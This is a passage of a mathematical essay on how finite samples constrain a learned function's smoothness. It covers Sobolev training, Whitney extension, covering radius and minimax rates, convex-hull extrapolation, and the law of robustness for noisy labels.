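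where gᵢ is the target's gradient at xᵢ. Such gradients are available when, for example, the target is a large network that engineers want to copy into a smaller one.

In tests on seven standard functions with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points, Sobolev training significantly reduced the test error on six, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With little data, matching the slopes of those bumps at a few points made predictions elsewhere worse, but with enough data Sobolev training reduced the error on this function too.

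This extra information does not rule out the bump. The bump and all its derivatives are zero outside its support, so adding it changes no value or derivative at any training input and leaves the Sobolev objective unchanged.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs, some ReLU network matches any chosen values and gradients. We could require a slope of a million at each of our three points and still get a perfect fit. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training can find such fits if the inputs are far enough apart. In that setting, an idealised version of gradient descent on a very wide two-layer network can fit arbitrary values and directional derivatives.

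Derivative data are much more useful when we also assume a bound on the second derivative. If we know only that the slope is at most 1, a label fixes the function to within 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. If we also know the slope at the training point and assume that the second derivative is at most 1, Taylor's theorem fixes the function to within 0.1²/2 = 0.005, which is twenty times tighter. Without the assumed bound on the second derivative, the derivative data would fix nothing at that distance.

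A similar problem arises with physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to fit data and obey a known differential equation. Training checks the equation at only finitely many points. In *On the convergence of PINNs*, Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) construct examples in which networks meet the training objective while their derivatives become arbitrarily large. For the simple equation f′ = 0, a staircase function that is flat at every checked point and steep between them would pass. Doumèche and colleagues prevent such overfitting by penalizing large weights, a preference that does not come from the data.

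### Bounds on higher derivatives

The same pattern holds if we measure smoothness by the second derivative instead of the slope. With one-dimensional inputs, any three points give a lower bound on the size of the second derivative, as pairs did for slope. Our three points have slope 1 on the left and −1/2 on the right, and every twice differentiable function through them must have a second derivative of exactly −1 somewhere. The parabola has that second derivative everywhere, so it attains the bound, as the tent did for slope. There is again no upper bound, because we can add a bump, whose second derivative grows like A/w².

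In several dimensions, it is harder to prove that a fit exists. Whitney's extension theorem applies when we know a Taylor polynomial at each training point, meaning the value and the derivatives up to some order. Suppose any two of these polynomials differ by no more than Taylor's theorem allows for a function whose derivatives of the next order are at most M. Then a single function has all of them as its Taylor polynomials, and its derivatives of the next order are at most a constant times M. For finitely many distinct inputs, some finite M always works, so every such sample has a fit with as many derivatives as we like, though those derivatives may have to be large.

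Usually we know only the function's values at the sample points. Yuri Brudnyi and Pavel Shvartsman conjectured, and Charles Fefferman proved, that checking small groups of points is then enough. If every group of at most k points has a fit whose derivatives of a chosen order have Lipschitz constant at most M, then the whole sample has a fit with constant at most C · M. Here k and C depend on the number of coordinates and the order, but not on the sample size. *A coordinate-free proof of the finiteness principle for the Whitney extension problem* (Carruth, Frei-Pearson and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof of this result, known as the finiteness principle.

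For the ordinary Lipschitz constant, McShane and Whitney's construction gives k = 2 and C = 1, so if every pair of points satisfies the bound, some function fits the whole sample with the same bound. For a bound on bending, Shvartsman showed that k = 3 · 2^(d−1) is enough, where d is the number of coordinates. That is three points on a line and six in the plane, but about 10^925 for a photograph with 3,072 coordinates. No training set has nearly that many points, so the principle holds but is useless as a practical check. Carruth and colleagues also cite a result by Fefferman and Bo'az Klartag that C cannot be arbitrarily close to 1 for a bound on bending, however large the groups are.

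### Two apparent exceptions

Engineers do sometimes recover a whole function from samples, which seems to contradict the bump argument. Polynomials are the simplest case. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through our three points, the parabola x(3 − x)/2, and its slope between 0 and 3 is at most 1.5. But the assumed degree is what excludes the alternatives. If we allow degree 3, every function

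x(3 − x)/2 + a · x(x − 1)(x − 3)

also fits, with any number a. At x = 2 its value is 1 − 2a, so once more every value is possible.

Fixing a polynomial's degree also doesn't prevent a steep fit. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives an example in which the polynomial through a set of points is much steeper than the function that joins them by straight segments. Berner and colleagues compare polynomials with networks that also have a modest number of parameters, and find that samples determine the polynomials but not the networks, so having few parameters isn't enough. A small ReLU network can be zero over an interval and rise somewhere else, which a polynomial of low degree can't do.

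The sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon made famous in 1949, concerns signals such as sound. Suppose that a signal has finite energy and contains no frequency above half a cycle per unit of time. Its values at the integers then determine it completely, through the formula

f(x) = sum over all integers k of f(k) · sinc(x − k), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu).

By Bernstein's inequality, a signal with this band limit that stays between −M and M has a slope no steeper than πM. This bound comes from the band limit and requires no samples. The bump violates the limit, because a function that vanishes outside a bounded interval contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Without the limit, even samples at every integer are too few to bound the slope, since for any A the function A · sin(2πx) is zero at every integer but has slopes as steep as 2πA.

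The theorem also requires infinitely many samples. Our three inputs are 0, 1 and 3, so adding A · sinc(x − 2) to a band-limited fit changes its value at 2 by A without changing its values at the inputs. Because A can be arbitrarily large, a finite sample doesn't limit how steep even a band-limited fit can be, unless we also assume a limit on the fit's size.

### Infinitely many samples

Now suppose the sample is infinite and dense in a region, meaning that it contains points arbitrarily close to every point of the region. It determines a continuous function completely there, because for any x in the region we can pick training inputs that approach x, and their labels must approach f(x). It also determines the function's Lipschitz constant on the region, since the steepest slope between sampled pairs approaches that constant as the sample grows.

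Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a function can have a bump in any of them. More samples will eventually reveal any particular bump, but a narrower one can still fit between the samples. So for any given function, some finite number of samples is enough to estimate its steepness as closely as we like, but no finite number is enough for every function.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* makes a guarantee that seems stronger than this, but the user can't tell when it has taken effect. Its method takes the steepest slope between any two samples so far and rounds it up to the next value on a fixed scale, such as the powers of 2. If the true constant is 5, the estimate becomes 8 as soon as two samples show a slope above 4, and it remains a valid upper bound from then on. For any non-constant function that has a Lipschitz constant, the estimate becomes a valid bound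 after finitely many random samples. But the number needed depends on the unknown function, and the method can return an estimate of 8 whether the true constant is 5 or a million.

For noisy measurements, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* suggests a workaround that uses a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound exceeds the true constant with probability at most α, and raising α makes it larger, so it can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. But α only limits how often the bound is too high. With α = 0.9, the bound may exceed the true constant nine times in ten or hardly ever, and we can't determine which from a finite sample.

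Derivative data show the same contrast between finite and infinite samples. We saw that a network can match any values and any gradients at finitely many points, even if the two contradict each other. This is impossible over a whole region. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a continuous function g differs from the gradient of f, continuously differentiable functions cannot come arbitrarily close to f in value and to g in gradient everywhere.

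*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) calls it "almost trivial" that an infinite dataset would leave no adversarial examples if the model had enough capacity, because the model could learn the right label for every possible input. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, about 10^7,398 for images with 3,072 colour values at 256 levels each, and a model that had memorised the right label for all of them would make no mistakes. But even an infinite stream of camera photographs may never include the slightly altered images that an attacker produces, and the learned function can still have a bump wherever a gap remains between the photographs and the altered images.

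## How many samples a smoothness assumption needs

A finite sample cannot limit the slope of a function, but if we assume a limit, the sample bounds the error. The previous section showed that if the target and the learned function both have Lipschitz constant at most L and match the training labels, they differ by at most 2Lρ anywhere in a region with covering radius ρ. The midpoint fit comes within Lρ of the target. For periodic functions of one variable with L = 1, *Approximation of Functions* (2026) gives the smallest achievable worst-case error as exactly half the largest gap between neighbouring samples, which is the covering radius.

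In classification with labels +1 and −1, a function that fits the labels with Lipschitz constant L stays positive within a distance ρ of any positive example if ρ < 1/L. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 allow L = 9.4, so a covering radius below about 0.106, half the class separation, would guarantee the right answer everywhere.

### Covering the unit cube

Suppose we want every point of the unit cube to have a training input within 0.05 of it in each coordinate. In one dimension, ten points are enough, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In d dimensions, the grid with these ten values in every coordinate has 10^d points. No other arrangement uses fewer, because each training input covers a cube with sides of 0.1 and volume 10^(−d), and together these cubes must fill a volume of 1.

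A random sample needs more points than the grid. If we divide the unit cube into 10^d cells with sides of 0.1, only points in a cell are within 0.05 of its centre, so the sample has to hit every cell. Random points often land in cells that already contain one, and the last few empty cells take many draws to fill. With M cells, hitting all of them takes M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) draws on average, or roughly M ln M.

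| Coordinates d | Grid points needed | Random points needed to hit every cell, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 100 | 519 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 236 billion |
| 784 | 10^784 | about 1.8 × 10^787 |

The last row corresponds to the size of an MNIST digit, which *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) treats as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A single uniformly mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every point in this cube, and the 60,000 training digits cover the cube no better. Any two corners differ by 1 in some coordinate, so no image can be closer than 0.5 to both. A sample of fewer than 2^784 images (about 10^236) therefore leaves some corner at a distance of 0.5 or more.

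The covering radius of n well-placed points on a d-dimensional surface generally shrinks like n^(−1/d), according to *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016). In *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* (2015), Reznikov and Saff found that random points have an expected covering radius of order (log n / n)^(1/d), and they worked out the exact constant for spheres. On a circle of radius 1, their formula gives about π ln n / n, compared with π/n for evenly spaced points. With a thousand points, the largest hole in the random sample is about seven times as wide as the holes between evenly spaced points.

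The extra logarithm matters only for the largest error. For the average error in one dimension, *Approximation of Functions* finds that random points lose only a constant factor. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (2020) calls a small covering radius "unnecessarily strong" as a requirement for tasks such as numerical integration. But a small average error does not protect against an attacker, who looks for the worst input.

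### Noisy labels

When labels contain random errors, a learner has to average several of them to estimate the target at a point x. If it averages the labels within a distance σ of x, the number of labels is proportional to nσ^d, so the random errors contribute a squared error proportional to 1/(nσ^d). The target at those inputs may also differ from f(x) by up to Lσ, which contributes a squared error of at most L²σ². Increasing σ reduces the first term but increases the second, and the best compromise is σ proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(d+2)).

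A cleverer method cannot beat this rate. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that if the target has s bounded derivatives, the best squared error that any method can guarantee for every such target is of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Statisticians call this a minimax rate because it describes the smallest achievable error on the least favourable target. A Lipschitz bound corresponds to s = 1. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone found the same rate for the average error over a region, and again an extra logarithmic factor for the largest error.

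Halving the squared error requires 2^(1 + d/(2s)) times as much data. For s = 1, that is about 2.8 times as much with one coordinate, and 2^51 times as much, or about 2 × 10^15, with a hundred. Noise accounts for little of the increase with a hundred coordinates. Even with exact labels and well-placed points, the squared error shrinks like n^(−2/d), so halving it still takes 2^50 times the data. This exponential growth with the number of coordinates is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

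### The checkerboard

These counts depend on L as well as d, and L may have to be large for a complicated target. For example, a score might have to equal +1 at the centre of each white square and −1 at the centre of each black square on a d-dimensional checkerboard with k squares along each side. Neighbouring centres are 1/k apart, so the smoothest such score has Lipschitz constant 2k. The earlier condition ρ < 1/L then requires every point to have a sample within half a square's width, which takes more than k^d samples. With eight squares along each side, k^d is 64 in two dimensions and more than a billion in ten.

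A learner that relies only on nearby examples cannot avoid this. If no training point falls in a square, the nearest-neighbour rule copies the colour of another square, and every square that shares a side with the empty one has the opposite colour. Bengio and LeCun make this argument precise for kernel machines with Gaussian bumps of equal width. Along any straight line, a sum of m such bumps changes sign at most 2m times. If a line crosses the decision boundary 19 times, as it does along a row of 20 squares, the machine needs at least 10 bumps, each centred on a training example.

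The parity function from the section on the smoothness prior is a checkerboard with two squares along each side. To compute it for d bits, a machine with Gaussian bumps centred on the possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps, or about 537 million for 30 bits. If the bumps can be centred anywhere, d + 1 are enough. So parity is hard for this method because each bump must be centred on a training example, not because Gaussian bumps represent parity poorly.

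Bengio (2009) concludes in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* that the difficulty of learning a function depends more on how many ups and downs it has than on how many input variables it has. A function of one variable that changes direction often can be harder to learn than a function of many variables that hardly varies. Decision trees, like kernel machines, have trouble with functions that vary a lot, because they fit a separate answer in each region of the input space.

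The argument is weaker if the learner doesn't need the exact boundary. Bengio and LeCun concede that when most inputs lie far from a wavy boundary, a straight line, which two Gaussians can produce, may be good enough. Bengio also concedes that if no regularity connects the ups and downs, no learning method will do much better than a local one.

The checkerboard has such a regularity, because if we know in advance that the target is a checkerboard and where its squares lie, one labelled example fixes the colour of every square. With that assumption we need far fewer examples, but the target is no smoother, since the score still has slope 2k between neighbouring centres.

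### When fewer samples are enough

Most points of the 784-dimensional cube look like random static rather than digits. If the real inputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the surface's intrinsic dimension replaces d in the counts above. Bengio and LeCun point out that this happens automatically for the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses only the distances between nearby examples. With eight dimensions instead of 784, covering a cube to within 0.05 takes 10^8 points, and halving the squared error of a noisy Lipschitz fit takes 32 times the data. But 60,000 points could cover the eight-dimensional cube only to within about 0.17 at best.

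Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found some evidence for low intrinsic dimension in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them, on these recordings. He put the reconstructed numbers back into the original network and measured its accuracy. Compressing to eight numbers, and in some cases only four, preserved the accuracy. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers, and CIFAR-10 seemed to need more than MNIST.

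These estimates describe what a trained network retains, and training tends to make it discard whatever doesn't help separate the classes, so they don't show that the images themselves vary in only eight ways. Bonnasse-Gahot cites earlier work for the claim that image data also have low intrinsic dimension. Bengio and LeCun are less optimistic about handwritten letters. Shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting a letter already takes six parameters, and elastic distortions and writing styles add many more. The surface formed by these images also bends sharply. As a W slides across the image, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times, so approximating the surface would take many small flat pieces. Even a sample that covered the whole surface would not cover the space around it.

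Compositional structure can also reduce the count, because a learner can reuse what it has learned about parts. Bengio and LeCun imagine an image with two small motifs, each of which can appear at any of D positions. A kernel machine needs a template for every combination, which is D² templates, or a million if D = 1,000. A network that detects each motif separately needs only 2 × D local detectors, or 2,000. More generally, according to Bengio and colleagues, N independent on-off features can distinguish up to 2^N regions of the input space, while the number of parameters grows only in proportion to N. With 20 features, that is up to about a million regions, and a nearest-neighbour rule would need an example in each.

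This is a count of what a network can represent, not of how many examples training needs to find the right features. The evidence that real tasks have this structure is mostly indirect. Bengio writes that he expects tasks such as vision to have underlying regularities. Bengio and colleagues point to the success of deep networks, including a fall in the best error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 26.1% to 15.3% in 2012. I think this is good evidence that smoothness in pixel space is not the only useful assumption, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from composition. Composition also doesn't make the learned function smooth, since a network that detects a motif may respond steeply to a change of a few pixels.

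A third possibility is that the target has more bounded derivatives. Stone's rate then improves dramatically, as these factors for halving the squared error show:

| Coordinates d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 | 67 million | 64 |
| 784 | 2 × 10^118 | 2 × 10^59 | 1.3 × 10^12 |

With s equal to half the number of coordinates, four times the data is always enough. But the rate leaves out a constant that depends on the size of the derivatives, and those derivatives can be enormous in classification. Suppose a score rises from −1 to +1 across a gap of width 0.2, close to the class separation on CIFAR-10, and is flat on both sides. By Taylor's theorem, its tenth derivative must reach at least 2 · 10!/0.2^10, or about 7 × 10^13, somewhere in the gap. Assuming ten bounded derivatives is plausible for some physical quantities,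 but a classifier that has to change its answer over a short distance can satisfy that assumption only with a bound too loose to help much.

### Whether test points lie inside the convex hull

The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest input to the largest. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, so the models in use all extrapolate.

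One experiment randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image, then measured the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, the share was 92% with 10 numbers, 21% with 20 and practically zero with 30. With raw pixels, the share fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew. In synthetic tests, low intrinsic dimension didn't keep the share high, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve. The share depended instead on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large even for a curve.

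One direction of Balestriero and colleagues' supporting theorem is wrong. It states that for points drawn uniformly from a ball, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull once the sample is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10^13 for d = 100. But Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite Peter Pivovarov's proof that the hull fills the ball only when the sample reaches roughly d^(d/2) points, or 10^100. For a cube, they cite a threshold of about 2.14^d, or 10^33. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that a much wider family of distributions also needs at least exponentially many points. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' main claim, since the hull is even harder to fill than they stated.

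The bound 2Lρ depends only on how near a new point is to a training point, and a point inside the hull can still be far from all of them. The hull of the training inputs 0 and 1 is the whole interval between them, but the midpoint is 1/2 away from both. Conversely, a thousand evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 come within about 0.003 of every point on the circle, yet every new point on the circle lies outside their hull. In the 784-dimensional cube, the hull of random points fills most of the cube once there are about 10^259 of them, but covering the cube to within 0.05 takes at least 10^784.

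*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images, but much closer to it than they would if the pixel values were shuffled at random. Classifying a test image can therefore count as extrapolation even if the image resembles a blend of training images.

Bonnasse-Gahot disputes that networks extrapolate. When images were compressed to four or eight numbers, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, and with sixteen about half were. Bonnasse-Gahot could therefore compare how well a test image's position relative to the hull and its distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify it correctly. Distance was the better predictor in most cases, and hull membership was unreliable. The main exceptions were the fully connected networks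 on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy.

The link between distance and accuracy supports the idea that coverage matters. But Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance in a space the network had learned, where images with very different pixels can lie close together. Two nearly identical photographs can also lie far apart there if the network is very sensitive to small pixel changes. Good coverage in that space therefore doesn't limit how fast the network's answer changes as the pixels change.

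## How noisy labels and small models force steep functions

Wrong labels can force a fit to be steeper than the target, which exact labels never do. Suppose we add a fourth point at x = 1.1 to the three used so far. The tent's value there is 0.95, but a measurement error makes the label 0. The slope between (1, 1) and (1.1, 0) is −10, so every function that matches all four labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, although the tent's is 1.

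Noisy labels force steepness less easily when inputs have many coordinates, because random points lie far apart and a function can change gradually between them. A smooth fit can then exist even if the labels are pure noise, but a model with few parameters may be unable to represent it. The law of robustness sets a minimum steepness for models that fit noisy labels too closely, and this minimum falls as the number of parameters grows.

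### The law and its assumptions

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) proposed the law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer, usually called two-layer networks. They conjectured that if such a network has k neurons and fits n typical data points perfectly, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/k). Keeping the constant bounded would then take about one neuron per data point, whereas fitting the labels takes about one neuron per d data points. They proved the conjecture when n is about as large as d, and for certain polynomial activations. For the general case, they proved a weaker statement that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound computed from the weights.

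Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a law that covers almost any kind of model. It concerns n independent draws of an input with d coordinates and a label between −1 and 1. Fix two numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes the following:

- The model has p parameters, which lie in a set of diameter W. Moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output at every input by at most Js, for some fixed J.
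- The inputs come from a mixture of k distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry (defined below) with constant c, and 10⁴ · k · log(8k/δ) ≤ nε².
- The noise level σ², which is the average variance of the label once the input is known, is positive.
- The dimension d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε², where L is the slope in question.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in the class whose training error satisfies

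(1/n) · sum over i of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε

has a Lipschitz constant of at least

(ε/σ) · √( nd / (C · c · (p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ))) ),

where C is a fixed number. Without the constants and logarithms, this is √(nd/p). The version that Bubeck and Sellke published at the NeurIPS conference has ε in place of ε/σ. That makes the bound slightly weaker, but it removes the need for the condition on d.

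The premise about training error means the model has fitted part of the noise, because even a perfect predictor, which outputs the average label at each input, has an expected squared error of σ². If the labels are +1 and −1 and a share η of them is flipped at random, then σ² = 4η(1 − η). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If those errors were random flips between two classes, σ² would be about 0.13. A model that fits every label exactly has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ would be about 0.36, compared with 1 for labels chosen by coin flips.

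For a data set the size of MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, the main term takes these values:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (equal to n) | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million (equal to nd) | 1 |

These slopes depend on the units of distance. The theorem's standard examples are a sphere of radius 1 and a cube of diameter 1, but the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 has diameter 28. If that cube is rescaled to diameter 1, a slope of 28 corresponds to a slope of 1 in the original pixel units.

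Bubeck and Sellke give explicit constants for a finite set of functions. With c = ε = 1, these make the bound 100 times smaller, so the 28 in the table would become 0.28. Any function that equals +1 at one point of the unit sphere and −1 at another already has a slope of at least 1, because no two points of the sphere are more than 2 apart. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing new at this size, but it is useful for showing how the minimum slope scales with n, d and p.

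### Isoperimetry and the proof

A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for every t ≥ 0,

where E f is the average of f over the distribution. In many dimensions, a gently sloping function is then almost constant on nearly all inputs. With d = 784 and c = L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most 4% of inputs, and by 1 or more with a probability of at most about 10^(−170). With L = 28, the bound for t = 1 is greater than 1 and rules out nothing.

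High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy the condition, once scaled to a size of about 1. So do distributions on some lower-dimensional curved surfaces, with the surface's dimension in place of d. A distribution made of two distant clusters does not, because a function can change slowly and still be +1 on one cluster and −1 on the other. The theorem therefore allows mixtures, and each class of images could be one component or several.

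The proof starts with a single function f, which has Lipschitz constant L and is chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. The average of f is at least 1 away from at least one of these values, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most 2 · exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half the training points carry that label, and f must match it at all of them to fit the data perfectly. Since the points are independent, the probability of a perfect fit is roughly exp(−nd/L²), apart from constants.

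A class of N such functions gets N attempts, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about

N · exp(−nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model can therefore fit coin-flip labels smoothly only if it can represent a very large number of different functions.

A model with p parameters, each taking one of m values, contains at most m^p functions, so log N ≤ p · log m. Real parameters vary continuously, but the assumption about J lets us round them to a fine grid without changing any output by much. Replacing log N with p · log m gives L ≥ √(nd/(p · log m)), apart from constants. With a thousand grid values per parameter, the factor log m alone would reduce the 28 in the table to about 11.

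For labels that are only partly noise, Bubeck and Sellke write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g is the target and zᵢ the noise. They show that a model with a training error below σ² − ε must almost certainly satisfy

(1/n) · sum over i of f(xᵢ)zᵢ ≥ ε/4,

so its outputs correlate with the noise. The average of f contributes little to this sum, because the noise nearly cancels over the sample. What remains is f's deviation from its average, which is of order L/√d under isoperimetry. Multiplied by n independent noise terms and averaged, it is of order L/√(nd). A correlation as large as ε is therefore extremely unlikely for any one gentle function, and the counting argument finishes the proof as before.

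For networks with D layers, the logarithm grows with depth and the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). The dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the individual layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate. Distillation transfers what a large trained network has learned to a small one. Bubeck and Sellke show that this can improve the trade-off for the small network only by a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

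### A smooth fit to random labels

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough. Their function is a sum of bumps, one for each training point:

f(x) = sum over i of yᵢ · g(‖x − xᵢ‖),

where g equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. On a unit sphere of high dimension, random points are almost always more than 1 apart. For 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, the chance that any two are closer is less than 10^(−33). At each training point, every bump but its own is therefore zero, and f matches the labels whatever they are.

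Bumps of radius 1 can still overlap between the training points, where their slopes may add up. Halving the radius, with g(a) = max(0, 1 − 2a), prevents the overlap and gives f a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its label, so f has n(d + 1) parameters, or 47.1 million for the MNIST-sized example.

With fewer parameters, we can first project the inputs onto a space with d′ = p/n dimensions, provided d′ is at least of order log n. Projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(d′/d), so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper by the same factor. With d′ = 49, the model needs about 3 million parameters, and the slope increases by a factor of √(784/49) = 4. This increase matches √(nd/p), so nobody can improve the law for general models by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

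The bump function f does not generalize, because a new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 from every training point, and f returns 0 there.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a fit behaves under attack. If an attacker can move each input by up to ρ, the squared error on the training set rises to at most (√R + Lρ)², where R is the ordinary training error. On new inputs, the error is at least σ², with or without an attacker. For the bump function with coin-flip labels, R = 0, L = 2 and σ² = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the squared error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training set but at least 1 on new data. So if a model has fitted noise, robustness on the training points is not evidence of robustness elsewhere.

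### The limit on the weights

The law holds only if the size of the parameters is limited, because a single unlimited number can store any amount of information. For example, one parameter could serve as an index into a huge list of functions. The model would then have p = 1 but contain as many functions as we like, so the counting argument would fail.

Bubeck and Sellke show that a three-layer network with one parameter can fit most random labels with a Lipschitz constant far below √(nd/p). The network divides the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, and the parameter selects one of the 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells. If the sample has at most 2^d/100 points, most points are alone in their cells, and with high probability some value of the parameter matches at least three quarters of the labels. The Lipschitz constant stays of order d^1.5. For d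 = 50, that is about 350, whereas √(nd/p) is about 24 million for the largest sample allowed.

The construction matters little in practice. It uses an artificial activation function that Bubeck and Sellke cannot write down explicitly, and the parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d). With only ten coordinates, that is 2^1024, too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number.

For two-layer networks, however, Shmalo (2026) claims in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* to prove the original conjecture up to one logarithmic factor. The claimed result holds for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear activation, with no limit on the weights, if the inputs come from a sphere in at least three dimensions or from a Gaussian distribution.

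The proof relies on the fact that each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat surface. Two neurons with weights of a million and minus a million can cancel if they bend the function along the same surface, and then one can merge them. Neurons that bend it along different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere. At a typical point of a neuron's surface no other neuron bends the function, so the slope across the surface jumps by exactly that neuron's coefficient. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, slopes lie between −L and L, which limits the jump to 2L. However large the original weights are, the function therefore has an equivalent description with limited coefficients, and the counting argument works again. (On a sphere, the limit also depends on where the surface cuts it.)

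This argument fails for smooth activations, which have no sharp bends. For a smooth activation s, a pair of neurons can compute (s(u + h) − s(u))/h, which does not become steep as h shrinks, even though the weights grow like 1/h. For Lipschitz activations in general, Shmalo proves the conjecture only in special cases, such as networks with a single neuron. It is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, so its proof is less settled than the results from peer-reviewed conferences.

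Shmalo also constructs a ReLU network with 2n hidden neurons that fits arbitrary labels on n well-separated points of a sphere with a Lipschitz constant below 5. This two-layer counterpart of the bump function shows that on the order of one neuron per data point is enough, as the conjecture suggests. Nobody knows whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons can reach the bound.

A small experiment in the paper suggests that training may not come close to it. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points with 24 coordinates and labels chosen by coin flip, using a penalty that favoured less steep functions. The steepness below is the largest slope found at the training points and 6,000 other points on the sphere.

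| Hidden neurons m | Training error | Measured steepness | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.152 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 0.136 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 0.128 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

With sixteen times as many neurons, the lower bound fell by a factor of four, but the measured steepness fell by only 14%. Shmalo notes that the penalty only approximates the Lipschitz constant and that training did not run to the true minimum. The widest network has exactly 2n neurons, so if the training points were far enough apart, it could have fit them with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

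A model therefore has to be large to fit noisy labels smoothly, but being large doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. A larger model can represent more smooth functions and also more rough ones, and the law doesn't determine which of them training selects.

### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues (ICML 2023) drop the assumption of isoperimetry. They prove a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a ball of radius 1 and any way of measuring distance. The factor √d disappears because a gentle function no longer has to be almost constant. In the two-cluster example, a gentle function can separate the clusters in any number of dimensions.

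The new bound is much weaker. Its explicit constant is ε/32, so even with ε = 1 the bound exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer than about n/1,000 parameters. For 60,000 images, that means fewer than 59 parameters.

Wu and colleagues present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights, but their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d. The conjectured bound is √(n/k), where k is the number of neurons. Their bound depends instead on the number of parameters, which is about kd in a two-layer network, so it gives √(n/(kd)).

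They also suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. A weaker lower bound is consistent with this but does not prove it. For isoperimetric data, a smooth fit still requires about nd parameters.

Their other theorem shows that, for models of any size, every function that fits the labels with error below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order ε · n^(1/d). This is because many points in a ball must lie close together, and when labels are noisy, some neighbouring points will have different labels. With labels between −1 and 1 and points at least n^(−1/d) apart, a constant of 2n^(1/d) is enough to fit the labels, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

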